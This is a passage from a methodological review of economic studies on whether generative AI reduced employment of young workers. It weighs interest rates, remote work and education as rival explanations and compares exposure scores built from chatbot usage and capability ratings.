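The control for interest rates is probably too crude to settle the question. Zens and colleagues estimated it from rate changes before 2020, which worked mainly through goods-producing industries, and it covers workers of all ages in fairly broad occupations. The control would barely capture the effect of a rate rise on software firms through their funding. Tucker estimated from wage records that monetary policy explains up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline, which is a better guide than the move from −0.179 to −0.178.

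*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* reports a much larger role for interest rates. Frank and colleagues multiply each occupation group's AI exposure by the Federal Reserve's policy rate in that month, rather than scoring occupations for rate sensitivity. They find that when the rate rises, unemployment risk in exposed jobs rises relative to other jobs. At a rate of 5%, this relationship accounts for most of the narrowing in the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. The regression gives a large and highly significant effect of exposure after ChatGPT's release if it omits the interest-rate term, but when that term is included, the terms for the ChatGPT effect are not significant and raise R², the share of variation that the regression explains, by less than 0.001.

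That is a strong reason to distrust regressions that date the event to November 2022 and ignore everything else, but it is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. The policy rate was near zero from March 2020 to March 2022, when working from home also protected office workers from layoffs, and it rose as that protection became less important. Any shock to office work with similar timing would make the interaction significant. The outcome is also unemployment claims, which mostly exclude young people who never got a first job.

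### Job ads and employment in Sweden

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, use this interval to separate the two events. They count 4.6 million ads on the country's largest recruitment site and estimate

ln(ads_it) = α_i + γ_t + β₁(PostRate_t × High_i) + β₂(PostGPT_t × High_i) + ε_it

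High_i is 1 for the quarter of occupations most exposed to generative AI. PostRate_t is 1 from April 2022 and PostGPT_t is 1 from December 2022, so β₁ is the relative change after the rate rise and β₂ is any further change after ChatGPT. The estimate of β₁ is −0.127, a fall of about 12% in ads. The estimate of β₂ is −0.062, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

How much of the estimated effect falls on the rate rise and how much on ChatGPT depends on how the researchers rank occupations. The main result uses an index that tracks AI's performance on benchmarks. With the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, the estimates become −0.022 for the rate rise and −0.096 for ChatGPT, and only the ChatGPT estimate is significant. The two rankings put 85% of occupations in the same quartile, so reclassifying the other 15% and losing some occupations in the matching are together enough to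 shift the estimated effect from the rate rise to ChatGPT.

Lodefalk and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with an effect of interest rates. The change in each occupation's job ads between January–March 2022 and May–November 2022 has almost no correlation with AI exposure (0.04). If the rate rise had reduced ads more in exposed occupations, the correlation should be clearly negative. Part of β₁ may therefore come from exposed jobs having had unusually many ads in 2020 and 2021, the regression's baseline period.

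Lodefalk and colleagues use Swedish tax records covering every employee to compare jobs within the same employer. For workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quarter of occupations, the estimated change in employment is close to zero through 2023, followed by a decline that reaches 5.5% in the first half of 2025. Employment rose 1.3% among workers over 50. The researchers conclude that interest rates reduced job ads in general, while AI shifted hiring away from young workers.

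A problem with the occupation codes makes that second conclusion doubtful. Their data contain no new codes after 2023, so they give each worker in 2024 and 2025 the latest code on record. A graduate who became a software developer in 2024 may still be coded as a shop worker from a student job, or have no code at all. The share of workers without a code rose from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. If 25 of 100 developers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year and employers hire 25 graduates as developers, the age group still has 100 developers. But if the new graduates' codes are missing or out of date, the recorded number falls to 75 after one year and 50 after two.

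Lodefalk and colleagues argue that outdated codes would make their estimate too small, but in this example they would make it too large. The decline begins in 2024, when the available codes end. It is nearly as large for workers aged 26 to 30 (4.9%), and Swedes typically finish university at 27 or 28. The firm-level fixed effects do not remove the error, because it puts workers in the wrong exposure group within the same firm.

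The size of the decline is also unreliable. About 70% of the cells for young workers are empty, and the regression adds 1 to every count before taking logarithms, so the estimated 5.5% decline is not a percentage change in employment. The Swedish register result will be useful evidence once someone re-estimates it with up-to-date occupation codes and a Poisson regression.

### Remote work

New staff learn by watching colleagues and asking questions, which is harder from home. In one field study, sitting near teammates increased the feedback that software engineers received by 18.3%. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, put this into a model of hiring in which a junior is worth

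V_J = (m − w + λV_S) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

to the firm. Here m is what the junior produces each year after subtracting the cost of supervision, w is the wage, λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, V_S is the value of a senior, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. With invented numbers, let m − w be $4,000, V_S $100,000, λ 0.3, r 0.05 and δ 0.15. The junior is then worth 34,000 ÷ 0.5 = $68,000. If remote work halves the yearly surplus to $2,000 and slows learning to λ = 0.2, the value falls to 22,000 ÷ 0.4 = $55,000, and the firm hires fewer juniors.

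Higher interest rates and AI that does junior tasks both reduce the value of a junior worker, so a fall in junior hiring is not enough to identify the cause.

Lambert and Schindler test the remote-work explanation with 243 million new hires from online career profiles in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They score each occupation by the share of its job ads in 2021–22 that offered remote or hybrid work. Across 683 occupations, the rank correlation between this score and AI exposure is 0.77. They then regress the junior share of new hires on the two scores. When they enter the scores separately, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure lowers the junior share by 1.34 percentage points, and the same increase in remote work lowers it by 1.69 points. When they enter the scores together, the AI effect shrinks to 0.41 points and the remote-work effect only to 1.42.

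The change follows the standard formula for an omitted variable:

AI alone = AI with both + (remote work with both × correlation)

Filling in the estimates gives −1.34 = −0.41 − 1.42 × 0.65, so a correlation of 0.65 in the weighted data explains the whole change. In this regression, remote work accounts for about 70% of the apparent effect of AI.

They also find that, among firms with similar exposure to both shocks, those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later reduced the share of juniors in their hiring or job ads by about 1 to 1.3 percentage points more than the others. But firms that adopted remote work may also adopt AI sooner. The economist David Deming argues in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that the pandemic broke junior jobs into tasks that machines could read. If so, part of the remote-work effect is an early stage of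 an AI effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression, with the same scores, on ADP payroll records, and the result reversed:

| Effect on junior share of hires (percentage points) | Scores entered separately | Scores entered together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure, online profiles, 2023–25 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, online profiles, 2023–25 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI exposure, ADP payroll, 2025 | −1.06 | −1.52 |
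| Remote work, ADP payroll, 2025 | −0.32 | +0.59 |

The payroll version also has a weakness, because it measures every year against 2019. The combined AI estimate for 2018 is already −0.59, so AI-exposed occupations took on an unusually high share of young people in 2019. Measured from 2018, the 2025 estimate would shrink from −1.52 to −0.93, still more than twice the figure from online profiles.

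The two studies define juniors differently, one by the seniority of the job and the other by age. Firms that went remote may have stopped using junior titles without hiring older people, which would reduce junior employment as measured by seniority but not by age. Age is the better definition for studying young people's employment, and the payroll records used in the age-based study do not depend on people keeping their profiles up to date.

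A more direct test is to look at jobs that are highly exposed to AI but mostly have to be done in person, such as those of bank tellers, bookkeepers, file clerks and receptionists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that even among jobs that cannot be done from home, employment of young workers grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. In Sweden, the drop in ads for exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release was large in occupations with little scope for remote work (−0.233) and close to zero in the others (−0.005). Remote work therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may well have reduced junior hiring in jobs that people do from home.

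### Education as a confounder or a channel

Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less skilled, and employers would then hire fewer of them. Because exposed occupations employ the most graduates, this drop in hiring would look like an effect of AI. College share would then be a confounder, a separate cause correlated with exposure, and the controlled estimate of −0.091 would be the better one.

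But a college degree also certifies much of what language models do well, such as applying written rules, drafting text and analysing data. College share therefore partly measures AI exposure, and controlling for it removes some of the effect the researcher wants to estimate. For this reason, Brynjolfsson and colleagues present −0.18 and −0.09 as the ends of a range.

An invented example shows how much controlling for college share can mislead. In it, AI reduces employment by 20 points in half of all occupations, and nothing else affects employment. The researcher's exposure score places 80% of occupations in the correct half. College share places 90% correctly, and the two measures' errors are unrelated.

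| Comparison | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| True effect of AI | −20 |
| High against low exposure score, no control | −12 |
| High against low exposure score, same college group | −5.6 |
| High against low college share, same exposure group | −13.3 |

In this example, controlling for college share halves the estimated effect of AI, much as in the payroll data, even though AI caused the entire decline. College share appears to matter more than AI only because it more accurately measures which jobs AI affects. Likewise, if weaker schooling were the only cause, a well-measured AI exposure score could pick up part of its effect.

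Measuring codified knowledge, the proposed channel, does not separate AI's effect from education's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score 7,514 job titles for codified knowledge, the kind people learn from books and written procedures. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in jobs that require more of this knowledge, but the relationship was no longer significant once they controlled for college share.

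Splitting the occupations by education is more informative. In occupations where at most 30% of workers have a degree, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. The gap extends to workers up to age 30. A decline in the skills of university graduates can't easily explain it, since few workers in these occupations have degrees. In occupations where at least 70% have a degree, employment of young workers fell overall and differed little by exposure. This suggests either that a shock hit all graduate jobs or that the exposure score ranks office jobs badly.

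The control also weakens the contrast between quintile 5 and the least exposed jobs more than the contrast between quintiles 5 and 3. No occupation in quintile 1 has many graduates, so comparing quintiles 1 and 5 at the same level of education relies on a small overlap. The overlap between quintiles 3 and 5 is larger. Without the control, employment in quintile 5 grew 16.6 points less than in quintile 3 (−0.179 against −0.013). With it, the difference is still 14 points (−0.091 against +0.049), so most of the drop between the middle and the top of the exposure ranking remains.

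### What a control can settle

A control that leaves the estimate unchanged is evidence against a rival explanation only if it measures the rival factor well. A random number for each occupation would also leave the estimate at −0.179. Researchers should therefore report whether the control predicts employment and, where possible, check that it did so in an earlier episode, such as a previous rise in interest rates.

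When a control is highly correlated with AI exposure, the regression relies on the few occupations where the two differ. A correlation of r multiplies the standard error by roughly 1 ÷ √(1 − r²), which is about 1.6 when r is 0.77. More workers or more months of data would not add such occupations, so the estimate would still depend on jobs such as tellers and therapists, which may be unusual in other ways.

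If both variables are imperfect measures, the regression gives more weight to the better one, whichever shock reduced employment. Lambert and Schindler tested this with simulated data in which only AI mattered. Even when the AI score contained as much random noise as signal, the regression wrongly attributed the effect to remote work in only 4.8% of cases. But the simulation does not cover the possibility that remote-work ads are a better measure than the AI score of which jobs AI can do, as college share was in the example above.

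They also check how strong an unmeasured shock would have to be to eliminate each estimate. For AI exposure entered alone, a shock that explained between 0.4% and 2% of the remaining variation in both exposure and the outcome would be enough. For remote work, it would have to explain 4% to 8%. The threshold for AI exposure is low enough that researchers could never be sure they had listed every relevant shock.

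The true effect of AI could therefore lie outside the range between the controlled and uncontrolled estimates, −0.08 and −0.18. It could be smaller than both if the controls omit another shock, or larger than both if the exposure score is noisy. Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes are more informative. If interest rates were the cause, the gap should have stopped widening as rates fell. If remote work were the cause, employment should have held up in exposed jobs that must be done in person. If university teaching were the cause, employment should have held up in exposed jobs that need no degree. The payroll data contradict all three predictions, so it is unlikely that any one of these shocks explains the whole gap. A combination still could, because each may have acted on a different set of jobs.

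## Re-running the estimate with a different exposure measure

Adding controls does not change how occupations are ranked by exposure. A researcher can test that ranking by replacing the exposure score while keeping the sample, outcome and regression the same. If the score measures a fixed property of each occupation, as the regression assumes, the estimate should hardly change.

### Ten usage-based scores in one regression

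Yin and Ogut ran this test on 13.1 million ACS records from 2015 to 2024, covering wage and salary workers aged 16 to 64 in 553 occupations. Their regression is

employed_iost = α_o + γ_s + δ_t + β(E_o × Post_t) + controls + ε_iost

The outcome is 1 if person i in occupation o, state s and year t has a job, and 0 otherwise. The regression has fixed effects for occupations, states and years, and controls for age, sex, education, marital status and children. Post_t is 1 in 2023 and 2024. Each exposure score E_o is measured in standard deviations, so β is the change in the employment rate associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

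The ten scores come from Claude conversations, Copilot conversations and Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure measure. The table calls this last measure the composite because it combines usage with capability ratings. "Consumer" means the chatbot on Anthropic's website, and "API" means software that businesses have built on Claude. Estimates are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

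| Exposure score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer, December 2024 | −0.116 (0.035) | −0.017 (0.035) |
| Claude consumer, August 2025 | −0.163 (0.033) | −0.072 (0.037) |
| Claude consumer, February 2026 | −0.222 (0.042) | −0.162 (0.047) |
| Claude API, August 2025 | −0.144 (0.035) | −0.062 (0.035) |
| Claude API, February 2026 | −0.152 (0.033) | −0.061 (0.036) |
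| Composite | −0.139 (0.035) | −0.003 (0.038) |
| Composite, February 2026 usage | −0.155 (0.031) | −0.001 (0.034) |
| Composite, reweighted to the workforce | −0.010 (0.045) | −0.020 (0.042) |
| Copilot applicability | −0.191 (0.042) | −0.161 (0.040) |
| Copilot, reweighted to the workforce | −0.110 (0.039) | −0.036 (0.041) |

With all years included, every estimate is negative. Among the eight scores that Yin and Ogut did not reweight, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest. The smallest, from the earliest Claude data, is that a standard deviation of exposure lowers the employment rate by 0.12 points. The largest, from the latest Claude data, is a reduction of 0.22 points. Across all ten scores, the largest estimate is 22 times the smallest.

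The scores move because the mix of conversations changes. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different exposure quartile, although the rankings at the two dates have a correlation of 0.85. During that time, Anthropic released a coding tool, changed its prices and signed up more businesses, so different people were using Claude for different things. The regression uses these later conversations to explain employment in 2023 and 2024.

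### How much of the spread is about AI

The second column of the table, which leaves out 2020 and 2021, shows a larger problem than the spread. Only two of the ten estimates are still statistically significant at the 5% level, and the composite estimate shrinks from −0.139 to −0.003. Office workers were more likely than others to keep their jobs during the pandemic, so a baseline that includes those years makes them appear to lose ground when other workers were rehired. Yin and Ogut write that the spread stays at about 1.8 without the pandemic years, but their estimates for that sample range from −0.001 to −0.162.

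The sample also changes with the exposure measure, because each score covers a different set of occupations. The regressions behind the table use between 8.6 and 12.3 million records, and part of the spread in the estimates may come from which occupations each score leaves out.

A second result of theirs attracts more attention. When they rebuild the composite separately from consumer and API conversations, the two versions give opposite signs in every release. The same vendor and the same classifier produced both, so they attribute the reversal to the different people using each channel. The signs depend on the pandemic years too:

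| Release | Consumer, all years | API, all years | Consumer, without 2020–21 | API, without 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −0.087 | +0.015 | +0.006 | −0.042 |
| November 2025 | −0.098 | +0.041 | +0.048 | −0.047 |
| February 2026 | −0.076 | +0.055 | +0.069 | +0.025 |

The standard errors are 0.04 to 0.06, and none of the API estimates differs significantly from zero. Without the pandemic years, the consumer estimates turn positive and two of the three API estimates turn negative. The difference in sign between the channels also disappears when plain conversation shares replace the composite, because both channels then give negative estimates (first table). The trend over time depends on the measure too. With plain consumer shares, the estimate becomes more negative, from −0.116 to −0.222, but with the composite rebuilt from each release it becomes less negative, from −0.113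 to −0.083. The channels also differ in more than who uses them, since businesses use the API mostly to automate tasks.

Yin and Ogut's standard errors are too small for the question because they cluster by state instead of by occupation. A nationwide fall in demand for accountants can therefore count up to 51 times, once for each state and Washington, D.C. When they cluster by 22 broad occupation groups in their appendix, none of nine estimates is significant. Even with clustering by state, their test of whether all ten employment estimates are equal narrowly fails to reject equality. That test treats the estimates as independent although they come from the same workers, so its result is unreliable whether or not it rejects equality. A better method is to draw occupations at random many times and recompute the difference between two scores' estimates in each draw.

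Yin and Ogut's results on pre-trends contradict one another. They report in the main text that none of seven scores shows a significant pre-trend, but in an appendix table that six of seven do. They argue that the spread across scores is informative even if trends were not parallel. That is true if the aim is only to show that the choice of score matters. But it does not justify treating the differences as errors around a true effect of AI, because the scores can also differ in how much of the pandemic recovery they absorb.

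### An outcome that misses most of the missing entrants

The employment rate in this regression is the share of people with a given occupation code who have a job. Like the unemployment rate by occupation, it leaves out people who have never worked.

Suppose 1,000 people have accounting as their current or most recent occupation and 844 of them are employed, which is the average rate in the sample. If firms had hired 50 fewer graduates, and those graduates had never become accountants, employment in the occupation would be 794 instead of 844, or 5.9% lower. But the graduates would be missing from the total too, so the employment rate would fall only from 84.4% to 83.6%. If they worked as waiters instead, they would raise the employment rate in the comparison group.

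The data also cover workers of all ages and end in 2024, when the payroll gap was smaller. So an estimate of −0.14 points, or 14 fewer people employed per 10,000, does not contradict a large decline in hiring of young workers. Among workers under 35, the main unweighted scores all give negative estimates, from −0.15 for the composite to −0.36 for Copilot. For men, all four scores give clearly negative estimates. For women, the two Claude scores give negative estimates, but the composite and Copilot give small positive ones.

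### The error in a usage-based score

Yin and Ogut give a formula for how a distorted score changes the estimate. Let Y be the outcome, E the occupation's true exposure and S the score the researcher has:

Y = βE + ε

S = λE + v

Here λ is how steeply the score rises with true exposure, and v is the part of the score unrelated to true exposure. With ordinary random error, λ is 1. In a chatbot's records, λ can exceed 1 because the people who use the chatbot most are also in the occupations where it can do most. Computer and mathematical workers account for 3.4% of American employment but 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of API conversations. Food preparation workers account for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of consumer conversations.

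A regression of Y on S gives the covariance of the two, divided by the variance of S. If S is unrelated to ε, then

Cov(Y, S) = βλ Var(E)

Var(S) = λ² Var(E) + Var(v)

so the estimate tends towards

βλ Var(E) ÷ (λ² Var(E) + Var(v))

Dividing top and bottom by Var(v), and writing κ for Var(E) ÷ Var(v), gives their version, βλκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1).

The units matter here. Yin and Ogut standardise the scores before running the regression, which multiplies the estimate by the standard deviation of S. After that step the formula simplifies to

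estimate per standard deviation = (true effect per standard deviation) × (correlation between S and E)

In the invented cases below, a standard deviation of true exposure lowers employment by 10 points and Var(E) is 1.

| Score | λ | Var(v) | Estimate per unit of score | Estimate per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Random error only | 1 | 1 | −5 | −7.1 |
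| Exaggerates exposed jobs, no other error | 2 | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| Understates exposed jobs, no other error | 0.5 | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Exaggerates exposed jobs, with error | 2 | 1 | −4 | −8.9 |
| Understates exposed jobs, with error | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −4.5 |

Error in the exposure score can make the estimated effect per unit of score double or half the true effect, but it can only shrink the estimate per standard deviation. The last two rows have the same estimate per unit but differ by a factor of two per standard deviation, about the spread that Yin and Ogut found. For the estimates from two standardised scores to differ by a factor of 1.9, one score must be 1.9 times as strongly correlated with true exposure as the other, for example 0.85 against 0.45.

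The formula cannot explain opposite signs. If both scores are positively correlated with true exposure, both estimates must have the sign of the true effect, apart from sampling error. A genuine reversal would mean that a score is related to ε, the other causes of employment changes, and the formula assumes no such relationship. About half of API conversations are computing work, so an API score is correlated with any shock to technology jobs, whether or not AI caused it. Correcting for who uses the chatbot will not remove this confounding.

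### Reweighting to the workforce

The proposed correction is to divide each occupation's score by its over-representation, ψ, which is its share of the platform's conversations divided by its share of employment. Computer and mathematical jobs account for about 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 3.4% of employment, so their ψ is about 9.4. The correction reduces the composite estimate from −0.139 to −0.010 (93%) and the Copilot estimate from −0.191 to −0.110 (42%). Yin and Ogut also apply it to Massenkoff and McCrory's regression of official employment projections for 2024–34 on observed exposure, where it reduces the estimated decline in projected growth per standard deviation from 0.70 to 0.38 points (45%).

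These percentages do not show that users' occupations account for 42% to 93% of the estimates, because dividing by ψ only suits a score that is proportional to ψ, and the composite is not. The composite is an average over an occupation's tasks that counts a task once its use passes a threshold, so it doesn't become ten times higher when Claude is ten times as popular among programmers. For example, if a programmer has a score of 0.75 and an office clerk has a score of 0.20, dividing by the ψ of their broad occupation groups (about 9.4 and 0.39) gives corrected scores of 0.08 and 0.51, which makes clerks about six times as exposed as programmers.

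Dividing an occupation's plain share of conversations by ψ gives back its share of employment, so the corrected score ranks occupations by how many people work in them. Yin and Ogut acknowledge this for plain shares, but the corrected composite shows signs of it too. Its top occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large, and cashiers are in quintile 2 of the GPT-4 ratings.

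They treat the original and corrected estimates as bounds on the true effect, which for the composite are −0.01 and −0.14. These bounds are valid only if the choice of tasks within each occupation biases the estimate in the same direction as the mix of occupations does, which nobody can check without comparable data on how workers spend their time. Random error can also put the true effect outside the bounds. In the table above, the two scores with error give −8.9 and −4.5, but the true effect is −10.

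Yin and Ogut's study is a good reason not to rely on a slope estimated from one release of one company's usage data, but it is poor evidence on the size of AI's effect. It tests only usage-based measures, so it does not show that estimates based on GPT-4's ratings are equally unstable.

### The payroll gap under other measures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their payroll comparison with five other exposure measures: suitability for machine learning, the original, language and image-generation versions of the AIOE index, and Copilot applicability. Under all five, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile was 10% to 13% below its November 2022 level by June 2026, compared with 12% under the GPT-4 ratings. Employment in the least exposed quintiles grew, and differences among older workers were small.

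An exercise in Yin and Ogut's appendix supports the same conclusion. When they measured exposure by February 2026 API usage in a version of the payroll comparison covering 196 occupations, the decline in the top group was 7.6%, compared with 10% under the original ranking. That difference of about a quarter is much smaller than the swings in their own regression.

Three of the five tests use versions of one index built from the same ratings of human abilities, so there are fewer than five independent tests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the results as graphs of employment levels. They do not report a regression or a kept-pace gap for each measure, so a reader can't tell how much the difference between quintiles 5 and 1 varies from one measure to another.

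The agreement among measures also weakens the link to chatbots. Suitability for machine learning describes an older technology, and the image-generation index describes a different one. If all of these measures predict the decline among young workers about as well as ratings made for language models, then the decline is not specific to jobs that chatbots can do, but affects a broad set of jobs that every measure ranks near the top. The result would also hold across measures if any other shock to desk work had caused it.

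### Why groups give steadier answers than slopes

A quintile comparison uses only the order of the occupations, while a slope also uses the distances between their scores, which are extreme in usage data. In the API data from February 2026, the average occupation has 0.1% of conversations and the largest has 14.2%, about 26 standard deviations above the average. If the score covers about a thousand occupations, weighted equally, that one occupation accounts for roughly two-thirds of the squared variation in the score. The regression line therefore depends mostly on the change in employment in that occupation. The highest Copilot score is only 3.4 standard deviations above the average.

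In an invented example with five occupations of equal size, two vendors' data identify the same occupations as exposed but differ on which one uses AI most.

| Occupation | Employment growth | Score from vendor A | Score from vendor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofers | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooks | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nurses | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Clerks | −4 | 1 | 9 |
| Programmers | −20 | 9 | 1 |

With either score, clerks and programmers form the exposed group, and their average growth is −12, which is 22 points below that of the other three occupations. The growth figures are the same in both columns, but the slope is almost three times as steep with vendor A's data (−11.1 points per standard deviation) as with vendor B's (−3.9).

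Grouping also hides some mistakes in the ranking, depending on where they occur. In the payroll data, employment growth relative to quintile 1 was −17.9 points in quintile 5, −14.5 in quintile 4 and −1.3 in quintile 3. If 30% of the workers in quintile 5 really belong in quintile 4, and the two groups keep their own growth rates, the measured figure for quintile 5 becomes

0.7 × (−17.9) + 0.3 × (−14.5) = −16.9

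which is hardly different. If those 30% belong in quintile 3, it becomes −12.9. Two measures can therefore disagree a lot about which office job is most exposed and still give nearly the same gap, as long as they agree on the boundary between the upper two quintiles and the rest.

Measures that differ in kind agree less on which occupations are most exposed. Yin and Ogut compared the top quartile of occupations by observed exposure with the top quartile by conversation share. Only about a fifth of the occupations on either list were on both, so if the lists are equally long, about a third of the occupations on one are also on the other. Part of the mismatch is because a large occupation generates many conversations even if few of its workers use AI, so researchers should divide conversation share by employment, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do.

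The steadier estimate is less precise than the slope if the effect is proportional to exposure. A good compromise is to rank the occupations by exposure from 0 to 100 and use the rank as the regressor, which keeps their order but removes extreme values.

### Handing tasks over and working with AI

The most informative alternative measure in the payroll study separates AI use that automates tasks from use that augments workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues run a long-difference regression of employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 on three standardised measures from the Anthropic Economic Index: the share of an occupation's conversations that automate a task, the share that augment the worker, and overall usage. A coefficient of −0.098 means 9.8 points less growth per standard deviation.

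| Age and measure | March 2025 release | Three later releases |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25, automation | −0.098 (0.018) | −0.084 (0.014) |
| 22–25, augmentation | +0.016 (0.021) | −0.010 (0.019) |
| 22–25, overall usage | −0.029 (0.018) | −0.023 (0.016) |
| 41–49, automation | −0.008 (0.010) | −0.008 (0.008) |
| 41–49, augmentation | +0.024 (0.010) | +0.024 (0.008) |
| 41–49, overall usage | −0.020 (0.025) | −0.006 (0.061) |

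Only automation has a significant coefficient among young workers, and that coefficient shrinks with age, from −0.098 at 22–25 to −0.036 at 26–30 and −0.006 above 50. Augmentation is associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

One coefficient is significant and the other is not, but this does not prove that they differ, so the difference needs its own test. The difference is −0.098 − 0.016 = −0.114. Its standard error depends on the correlation between the two estimates, which the paper does not report, but it cannot exceed the sum of their standard errors, 0.039. The difference is therefore at least 2.9 standard errors from zero. In the later releases, the difference is −0.074, at least 2.2 standard errors from zero.

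These coefficients barely change between releases, although only the later releases include API use. That contrasts with the doubling in Yin and Ogut's table, and may be because the automation share, as defined in the formula above, is a ratio within an occupation. If programmers double their use of Claude without changing how they use it, automated and total conversations both double and the share stays the same, so an occupation's over-representation on the platform cancels out. The ratio does not remove differences between programmers who use Claude and those who do not.

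This is better evidence for a role of AI than the gap between quintiles, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously be worse in jobs where people hand tasks over to a chatbot than in jobs where they work through tasks with one. But the measure partly separates jobs that use AI from jobs that do not, because many occupations have an automation share of zero and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also assign zero to occupations with hardly any Claude use. They find similar patterns after dropping low-usage occupations, which limits this concern. The regression also does not control for education. Occupations with clerical or coding tasks may have both high automation shares and weak demand for reasons unrelated to AI, and repeating the regression among occupations with similar college shares would test this.

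### Scores that rise as AI improves

All the measures so far give each occupation one score, although AI can do much more in 2026 than it could in 2022. Dominski and colleagues instead score each occupation at four stages of the technology and use the change in score between stages. The stages are machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They date widespread use at work to March 2023 for chatbots, January 2025 for reasoning models and January 2026 for agents.

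A language model split 19,281 O\*NET tasks into 99,157 smaller steps. Preparing a tax return, for example, was split into steps such as gathering documents, computing income and entering data. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then rated each step at each stage on how much time AI could save, whether AI could complete the step alone to a professional standard, and whether people keep an advantage because the step needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement. The exposure score is the average of these ratings.

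For studying recent employment, the change in an occupation's score since the pre-chatbot stage has an advantage over the 2026 score. If older software could already do much of a job, the job's 2026 score may be high even though it has changed little, and the change is what should matter for hiring since 2023. The score also varies over time within an occupation, so a regression can test whether employment falls after the score rises.

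The 8% decline in employment among workers under 30 per standard deviation of exposure comes from this measure, in three-year windows ending in 2026. Windows ending in 2025 give declines of 3% to 5%, so the decline grew as the technology improved and spread. Employment across all ages did not fall significantly. A placebo test for 2017 to 2022 showed no comparable pattern among workers under 30.

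The breakdown by occupation gives less support to the idea that more AI capability means fewer jobs. AI capabilities advanced most in technical occupations, but these contribute little to the estimate. Most of the decline comes from office support and especially customer service, measured against health and service jobs whose exposure rose little. The decline is also concentrated among young people without a degree, whereas college graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations. The measure therefore identifies a group of occupations that lost young workers, but within that group, occupations with larger AI improvements did not lose more of them. Controlling for the change in telework in each occupation leaves the estimate almost the same, but also controlling for the level of telework cuts it by up to half.

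The models that scored the earlier stages may have been trained on text about later job losses, so hindsight could have affected their scores, as with the 2026 ratings by Mouchel and colleagues.

A score from before ChatGPT avoids this. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses the original 2021 AIOE index to compare the top and bottom quartiles of occupations. It estimates how much an extra year of schooling or experience adds to pay, using CPS earnings from 2018 to June 2026. After ChatGPT's release, the return to a year of schooling fell by 0.55 log points in the top quartile relative to the bottom, from a starting point of 7.5. The return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 for those with 25 years. The choice of score is especially important for this outcome. AIOE ranks well-paid desk jobs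 highly, so anything else that reduced the value of a degree in those jobs would produce the same result. The paper partly addresses this by letting each occupation have its own returns before the release, which leaves the schooling estimate at −0.58.

### Ratings that depend on the model doing the rating

Dominski and colleagues note that Yin, Vu and Persico warn against treating exposure scores as fixed, because the scores differ substantially between the language models that rate the tasks. Yin and Ogut kept the capability ratings constant in their test because of this concern, so their spread of 1.9 does not include variation between rating models.

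Averaging several models' scores reduces error only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. Suppose one model's error varies as much across occupations as true exposure does. By the formula for standardised scores, its correlation with true exposure is then 1/√2, or 0.71, and a true effect of −20 points would appear as −14. Averaging three models with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to a third, which raises the correlation to 0.87 and gives an estimate of −17. If half of each model's error variance is common to all three, the correlation is only 0.77 and the estimate is −15.5. Models trained on much of the same text probably share many errors, so averaging models from three companies would reduce error less than averaging three independent raters.

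Random disagreement between raters makes an estimated effect too small, so it can't create a decline where there was none. Errors that correlate with other features of an occupation are more serious. If a model rates all office work as highly exposed, the estimated effect of exposure will include whatever else happened to office work. Averaging its scores with those of other models that do the same makes the problem look smaller without fixing it.

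### A routine for reporting

1. **Choose the measures before looking at employment.** A reasonable set is β as the main measure, α, the language version of AIOE, the Copilot score for the AI's own activity, and the automation share from the earliest Claude release. Count versions of one index as one test.

2. **Use the same occupations for every measure.** Run each regression on the occupations that have all the scores, and report what share of employment they cover. Then repeat each one on its own full set, so that readers can see how much coverage matters.

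3. **Report one unit throughout.** The growth gap between quintiles 5 and 1, in points, works for every measure and sits easily beside the kept-pace gap. For a slope, use the occupation's rank, or give the estimate per standard deviation together with the distance of the highest score from the average. If that distance is more than about five standard deviations, a few occupations are probably determining the result.

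4. **Vary the baseline too.** A difference between measures that disappears without 2020 and 2021 is a difference in how each score handles the pandemic.

5. **Compare measures with each other, not each with zero.** Draw occupation groups at random with replacement, re-estimate with both scores in each draw, and report the interval for the difference. Two estimates from the same workers can differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap.

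6. **Work out how much shrinkage to expect.** If the main measure were true exposure, another measure's estimate per standard deviation should be the main estimate multiplied by the correlation between the two. The correlation between β and the Copilot score is 0.73, so an estimate of −10 with β should become about −7.3 with Copilot. A much smaller figure suggests that β is picking up something other than AI exposure. A larger one suggests that Copilot's records measure exposure better, or that they are more closely tied to another shock.

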